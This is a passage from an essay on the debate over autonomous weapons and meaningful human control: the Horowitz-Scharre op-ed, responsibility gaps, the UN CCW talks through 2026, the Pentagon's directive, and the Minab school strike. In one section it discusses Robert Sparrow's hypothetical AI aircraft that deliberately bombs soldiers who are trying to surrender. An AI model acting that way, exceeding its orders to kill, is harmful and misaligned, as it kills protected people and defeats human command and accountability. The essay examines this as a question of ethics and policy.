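The op-ed's requirement that operators be well informed is nearly the same as the second component, and predictable behaviour belongs with the third. The limit on autonomy has no direct counterpart. It is also the vaguest safeguard, because it depends on how broadly someone defines the mission. Destroying one known radar takes little autonomy, but suppressing a country's air defences might take a lot. CNAS's *Stephen Hawking Doesn't Have to Fear Killer Robots* (2015), published two months after the op-ed, is more concrete. It suggests limiting where and how long a weapon may operate, and designing it to attack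 only military hardware.

In their primer, Horowitz and Scharre count supervised missile defences among the weapons that people already control meaningfully because, they argue, trained operators understand them. Patriot is a difficult case for that claim. The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol, got no answer to a query and had a minute to act, which put them uncomfortably close to the position of the person watching the light. Hawley concludes from his years with Patriot that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The three components are still a reasonable standard, but armies can fail to meet it even with weapons they have used for decades.

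The primer leaves open whether meaningful human control should be a new legal rule or just a way of following the existing ones. CNAS (2015) likewise told delegates in Geneva that it took no position on whether the CCW should adopt the concept. States have since endorsed the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. But Amoroso and Tamburrini point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that states agree only on this principle and have not settled what such control requires.

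### A radar at an airport

Suppose a commander sends a weapon like the Harpy to spend two hours searching a valley for air-defence radars. The weapon dives into the weather radar at a civilian airport and kills two technicians. Who is responsible for their deaths depends on what went wrong.

If the designers knew that the weapon could not tell the two kinds of radar apart but nobody told the commander, she could not have made an informed decision, and most of the blame belongs to whoever trained her and declared her ready. If she did know, and also knew about the airport, the blame is mostly hers. The Patriot case suggests that when training is at fault, so many people may contribute a little that in practice nobody bears any real consequences.

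The hardest case for the op-ed is one in which the commander, the engineers and the testers did nothing wrong. Suppose the weapon passed its tests, the commander understood it, and the airport lay outside the search area, but a military radar's signal bounced off a wet hillside in a way no one had ever seen, and the weapon followed it to the airport. Horowitz and Scharre would keep "wildly unpredictable" weapons out of service, but this one had seemed predictable beforehand.

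A simple malfunction, such as a jammed fin that makes the weapon fall on the airport, raises no new problem. It could happen to any guided bomb, and investigators would ask the same questions about maintenance and manufacture.

Horowitz and Scharre would presumably want the commander to see the two deaths as her own doing in each case, even if nobody could fairly punish her. That is demanding but not strange, since a driver who kills a child through no fault of her own often feels something similar.

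### Is launching the weapon a decision to kill?

Horowitz and Scharre want humans to make the decisions about taking human lives, but they do not want to rule out weapons that select their own targets. These positions are compatible only if launching such a weapon counts as a decision about taking human lives.

Human Rights Watch says it does not. It treats deploying such a weapon and attacking with it as separate decisions, because the lawfulness of an attack depends on conditions at the moment of the strike. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, therefore defines such control as control over selecting and engaging targets, so a human launch is not enough. The two sides largely agree on the facts. Scharre and Sayler (2016) also describe a weapon that people program and launch, and that can then choose its own targets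 over a wide area.

The primer contains a partial reply. Soldiers have always relied on decisions by others. A pilot may bomb a building that lawyers and staff officers selected, and a commander who sends a squad into a house lets the soldiers decide whom to shoot. But Horowitz and Scharre add that responsibility for those other decisions "lies with other humans". With an autonomous weapon, there may be no other human who chose the particular target, so the commander would have to answer for a choice that no person made.

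How serious this is depends on how much the commander decides at launch. If she has just surveyed a small stretch of desert and sends a weapon to hunt radars there for ten minutes, she has decided nearly everything that matters, much as if she had ordered an artillery barrage. If she releases it over a province for several days, her decision is more like setting a policy. Human Rights Watch's claim is convincing for the long patrol but much weaker for the ten-minute search. The primer leaves open whether humans must control each attack. Article 36 thought they must, though it accepted that one attack might include several targets.

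### The accountability gap

Human Rights Watch also argues that the law could seldom hold anyone responsible for what a fully autonomous weapon did. A crime requires a guilty state of mind, which a machine lacks, and punishing a machine would serve no purpose. A court could hold the commander or programmer directly responsible only if they had meant the weapon to commit a crime. Usually the commander would not have ordered the particular attack, and the programmer would not have intended it.

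Commanders can also be liable if they knew or should have known about subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. But this doctrine requires a subordinate who can commit a crime, and a commander might be unable to predict the weapon's action or stop it in time. Victims who sued would face other obstacles. American law, for example, generally shields the government and its weapons contractors from such claims. A compensation fund could pay victims without proof of fault, but Human Rights Watch objects that this would not assign moral blame.

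Part of this argument treats the weapon as something like a soldier, which Horowitz and Scharre deny. If the weapon is a tool, one can ask whether the commander used it recklessly, as one would with artillery. Armies can also discipline people without convicting them of a crime, as the proposed reprimand over White's death shows. Still, the practical worry is strong, since nobody was punished for the Patriot deaths even though people were at the controls.

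### Sparrow's argument and a reply

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a moral version of the argument in 2007. He imagined an aircraft with sophisticated artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whom we should try for the war crime. The designers built the machine to learn and act in ways they could not predict, the commander did not order the bombing, and nobody can punish the machine because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong because fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for each killing.

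Sparrow's machine is far more autonomous than a Harpy. It acts for reasons, and it is independent enough that the people behind it can't be blamed for what it does, but not independent enough to be blamed itself. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier. Horowitz and Scharre insist that weapons are not moral agents, which is a good answer for existing weapons, but they give no argument that it would hold for a machine like Sparrow's.

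In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, published less than three months after the op-ed, Simpson and Müller (2015) use the same comparison to argue against him. We readily hold a warlord who arms children responsible for the people the children kill, they argue, and someone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot would be responsible in the same way.

They do accept a smaller gap in responsibility. Engineers build a bridge to withstand certain loads and weather. If it collapses because a driver took a seven-ton lorry over a five-ton limit, or because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, that person is to blame. But if it falls in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is. Robots would also have to meet a required level of reliability, and if one killed a civilian in circumstances beyond those it was required to handle, there might be no one to blame.

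Simpson and Müller think the crucial question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman in which twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so about 40 will die. One policy nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but the policy is objectionable because it makes a million people five times as likely to die for the benefit of the rest. Another policy removes the risk for ten million people and halves it for the others, so about ten people will die and everyone is safer than before.

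Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble the second policy. The army using them would take its own soldiers out of danger, and civilians on the other side would face less risk than they would from human troops. Simpson and Müller would permit the weapons only if that is true and the risk to civilians is as low as the technology allows. They want governments to test and license the weapons, and sum up their position as "Regulate; don't ban." They admit that other objections might still count against using the weapons, for instance that they could make governments too ready to go to war.

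Sparrow later moved some way towards his critics, granting in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than opponents had usually admitted. He still supports a prohibition, but now bases it on a deeper account of what makes killing in war permissible.

Simpson and Müller's distinction between blame and responsibility also helps clarify the op-ed. In one of their examples, a company sells a malaria drug knowing that it will cause a few patients to hallucinate. If the drug is valuable and as safe as morality requires, the company is not to blame for those cases, but it is responsible for them and may owe compensation. Horowitz and Scharre need a distinction like this so that a commander can be responsible for the deaths at the airport without having done anything blameworthy.

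A licence that permits one civilian death for every hundred enemy fighters does not address Horowitz and Scharre's other fear, that the people who use autonomous weapons will stop feeling responsible. It might even make this worse, if commanders came to see civilian deaths as part of an approved error rate.

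## How was the op-ed received, and what has become of its position?

Few people seem to have answered the op-ed directly. Horowitz's university listed the New York Times article with a one-line summary quoting the claim that autonomy could bring "more accuracy and fewer civilian casualties". Russell Brandom wrote the main reply for the technology site The Verge, three days after the op-ed was published. Most of the discussion that followed that summer was about a ban in general.

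### Brandom's reply

Horowitz and Scharre want people to "face the horror of war squarely, not outsource it to machines". Brandom (2015), in *The debate on lethal robots is starting too late*, shares their unease about machines that kill. He objects, however, that armies already outsource that horror to drone crews, who see the killing but cannot change it.

Brandom's evidence comes from the American drone programme. A few days after the Geneva meeting in April, the White House announced that a strike in Pakistan had mistakenly killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that drone strikes had killed between 400 and 900 civilians in Pakistan since 2004, about a quarter of them children. The National Security Agency often located targets by the SIM cards in their phones, but one target might have as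 many as 16 cards, many used by friends and family. Brandom's example of the human at the controls is Brandon Bryant, a former drone pilot whom he holds responsible for 1,626 deaths. Bryant took orders from elsewhere, often based on metadata and algorithmic rules for finding possible targets. He could not leave until his tour ended, and then someone else would replace him.

The hostages' deaths are weak evidence for Brandom's point, because even a crew that was free to refuse might not have known who was in the building. Bryant is a better example. He had post-traumatic stress disorder, which Brandom says is common among drone pilots. This agrees with the op-ed's claim that such pilots are not morally detached from war. But it also suggests that someone can feel responsible for a killing without having had much say in it, and Horowitz and Scharre want people to feel responsible and to have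 a say.

Horowitz and Scharre had partly answered this in their March primer, which noted that pilots rely on lawyers and staff officers to choose targets. A pilot's lack of discretion matters less if other people have used their judgment earlier. Brandom's remark about algorithmic rules complicates this answer because it implies that software was already doing some of that earlier work.

Brandom also makes Horowitz and Scharre sound stricter than they are. They accept some weapons that choose their own targets, provided that the person who launches one knows how it will behave. Brandom says they want, in essence, "a person behind the wheel", and likens their proposals to the controls on nuclear reactors or chemical weapons. He thinks autonomous weapons seem inevitable because so much of the military system around them is already automatic, but he does not recommend deploying them.

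He discussed the op-ed alongside a comment in Nature that week by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, which also did not demand an outright ban. Russell wrote that almost all CCW member states agreed on the need for meaningful human control, but that the meaning of "meaningful" was "still to be determined". Horowitz and Scharre had proposed a meaning for the term two months earlier.

### The open letter

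In late July the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". More than a thousand scientists and technology figures signed it, including Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Stuart Russell.

The signatories warned of a destabilising arms race in weapons that almost anyone could afford to build. The op-ed's main argument does not address this worry, which would remain even if the weapons were good at telling soldiers from civilians. If anything, better sensors would make cheap autonomous weapons more attractive to buyers. Horowitz and Scharre had raised the danger of a flash war, which concerns how the weapons might interact once rival states have them, but they said much less about how far the weapons might spread.

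Scharre (2015) replied within days in *The Open Letter on the Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*. He called the letter "a valuable step forward" and did not dispute its warning about an arms race, but he asked what its terms meant. He pointed out that most countries have ministries of defence and none of offence, and asked how anyone would tell an offensive weapon from a defensive one. This is a fair question about the wording, but it does not show that a ban would be wrong. The negotiators of any treaty have to agree on definitions, and Horowitz and Scharre's own safeguards rely on equally loose terms.

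Horowitz and Scharre also wrote an article that summer for IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, titled *Ban or No Ban, Hard Questions Remain on Autonomous Weapons*. In a 2018 piece for the magazine, which CNAS (2018) excerpted, Scharre wrote that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still have "major disagreements about how that technology is likely to play out", and that these have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering. This describes the dispute better than the op-ed did, since the op-ed concentrated on whether the technology would improve.

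### Kaplan's case for the weapons

On 17 August The New York Times published *Robot Weapons* (Kaplan, 2015), a more enthusiastic argument against a ban. Jerry Kaplan, who taught about the ethics and impact of AI at Stanford, asks readers to imagine a land mine with a cheap camera. An ordinary mine explodes under whoever steps on it, often long after the war has ended. Kaplan's mine could tell adults from children, look for a uniform or a weapon, or attack only military vehicles. He says the letter's signatories would ban this improvement.

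Kaplan's example has two weaknesses. Most countries have already given up anti-personnel mines by treaty, so their alternative to a clever mine is no mine. Armies also tend to use mines defensively, so a ban on "offensive" weapons might not cover them, which is the problem of definition that Scharre had pointed out.

Kaplan also argues that machines do not panic, hate or shoot to save themselves. Citing the philosopher B. J. Strawser on the duty to protect soldiers, he concludes that if a machine can do a dangerous job in place of a person, "we have a moral obligation to use it", provided it is as effective as a human soldier and fully controllable. He thinks a ban would fail because adversaries with other ethical standards could still get the weapons, but those adversaries could also ignore the international standards and testing he proposes instead.

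Kaplan agrees with Horowitz and Scharre about a ban and about the promise of better sensors, but disagrees with them about human control. Kaplan asks how many soldiers might die while waiting for a person to approve something a computer could do instantly. Horowitz and Scharre accept that some weapons must act without such approval, but make human control a condition of using them.

### The UN talks

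At the end of 2016 the CCW's member states set up a Group of Governmental Experts, the formal group the campaigners had asked for in 2015. It has met in most years since. In 2023 the states told it to draft elements of a possible agreement, leaving open whether the agreement would be binding. The wording was still in dispute in March 2026, when the American delegation opposed the phrase "human control" and reportedly offered "good faith human judgment and care" instead. The United States had also preferred to speak of judgment in 2015. The group still agreed on a set of elements by September.

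The treaty's review conference in November then had to decide what to do with them. Delegates reached a deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of experts will report back in 2028. The deal leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, likewise reports that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

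Because the CCW decides by consensus, Russia was able to block formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts. Stanciuc reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil and Ireland, which wanted rules, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

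Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Only seven had called for a ban at the April 2015 meeting. Support for new law has clearly grown, but the numbers aren't directly comparable, because a binding instrument could allow some autonomous weapons and regulate them. A treaty of that kind would be compatible with the op-ed. So far, states have agreed on neither the ban that Horowitz and Scharre opposed nor the detailed rules for safe use that the two wanted governments to start on immediately.

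### The Pentagon's directive since 2015

The op-ed's approach has done better in Washington, partly because Scharre and Horowitz helped write the policy. Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, and Horowitz led its revision a decade later as the Pentagon's first director of emerging capabilities policy, according to Inside Defense.

The revised directive took effect on 25 January 2023. Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", and the text supports this. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) kept the rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon must now finish its attack within the area its commander intended, as well as within the intended time. CNAS had suggested limits on both in July 2015. A new working group also gathers information for the senior officials who approve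 weapons. According to Breaking Defense (2023), Horowitz stressed that those officials still made the decision. The directive does not apply to mines, so it would not cover Kaplan's invention.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes a letter of protest from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an enemy might deliberately cause such incidents by manipulating systems the military had rushed into the field. Scharre had described the same danger in his 2016 report on operational risk.

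According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had taken coercive action earlier in the year against one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, over similar safeguards. Anthropic had refused to remove limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

Officials still describe responsibility much as Horowitz and Scharre did. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), commanders "remain personally accountable" under the June memorandum. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that responsibility for using AI tools lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". But the official also suggested that the directive keeps a human "in the loop" whenever the military uses autonomous capabilities. That is misleading, because the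 directive sets out how autonomous weapons can be approved.

Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not as concerned about the rewrite, because he trusted the military to prioritise reliability. The Army's neglect of Patriot's known flaws is a reason to be less confident. But Horowitz saw an opportunity for Congress to require by law that people stay central to decisions about using force. This is close to what he wrote in 2015, with more emphasis on legislation. A Senate bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither the bill nor the directive defines those levels.

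The Pentagon is preparing to use drones on a much larger scale. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo from the officials setting it up gives 1 October 2027 as its start date. They describe its mission as building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange" (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). People can fly cheap drones remotely, so the new command does not prove that the United States will field many weapons that choose their own targets. Still, a force with far more drones than pilots would have a strong reason to let the drones choose more of their targets.

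### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 tests Brandom's objection. An American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). NOTUS notes that the military had labelled the girls' school a military facility, reportedly because its data were out of date. Newsweek also describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI as well.

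American forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system that reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude, and it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven supports people who select targets, and nobody has reported that a weapon chose the school on its own. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore not have prevented the strike.

Brandom's objection still applies, because it concerns people who approve attacks on information they cannot check. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working at once, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school. But if the person who approved the strike saw only an old label marking the building as military, the approval meant very little. It would also have failed Horowitz and Scharre's own test, which requires operators to know enough about the target to be sure that an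 attack is lawful.

The reported warnings suggest a different explanation. If someone raised the alarm and others ignored it, people had a chance to use their judgment and didn't. That would be a failure of command, and better software might not have helped. Old information can also mislead armies when no AI is involved. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps.

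The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Amodei's first point doesn't answer Brandom, who never denied that a person fires the weapon. Nobody has established publicly whether AI proposed the school as a target, who approved the attack, or whether the warnings reached them in time.
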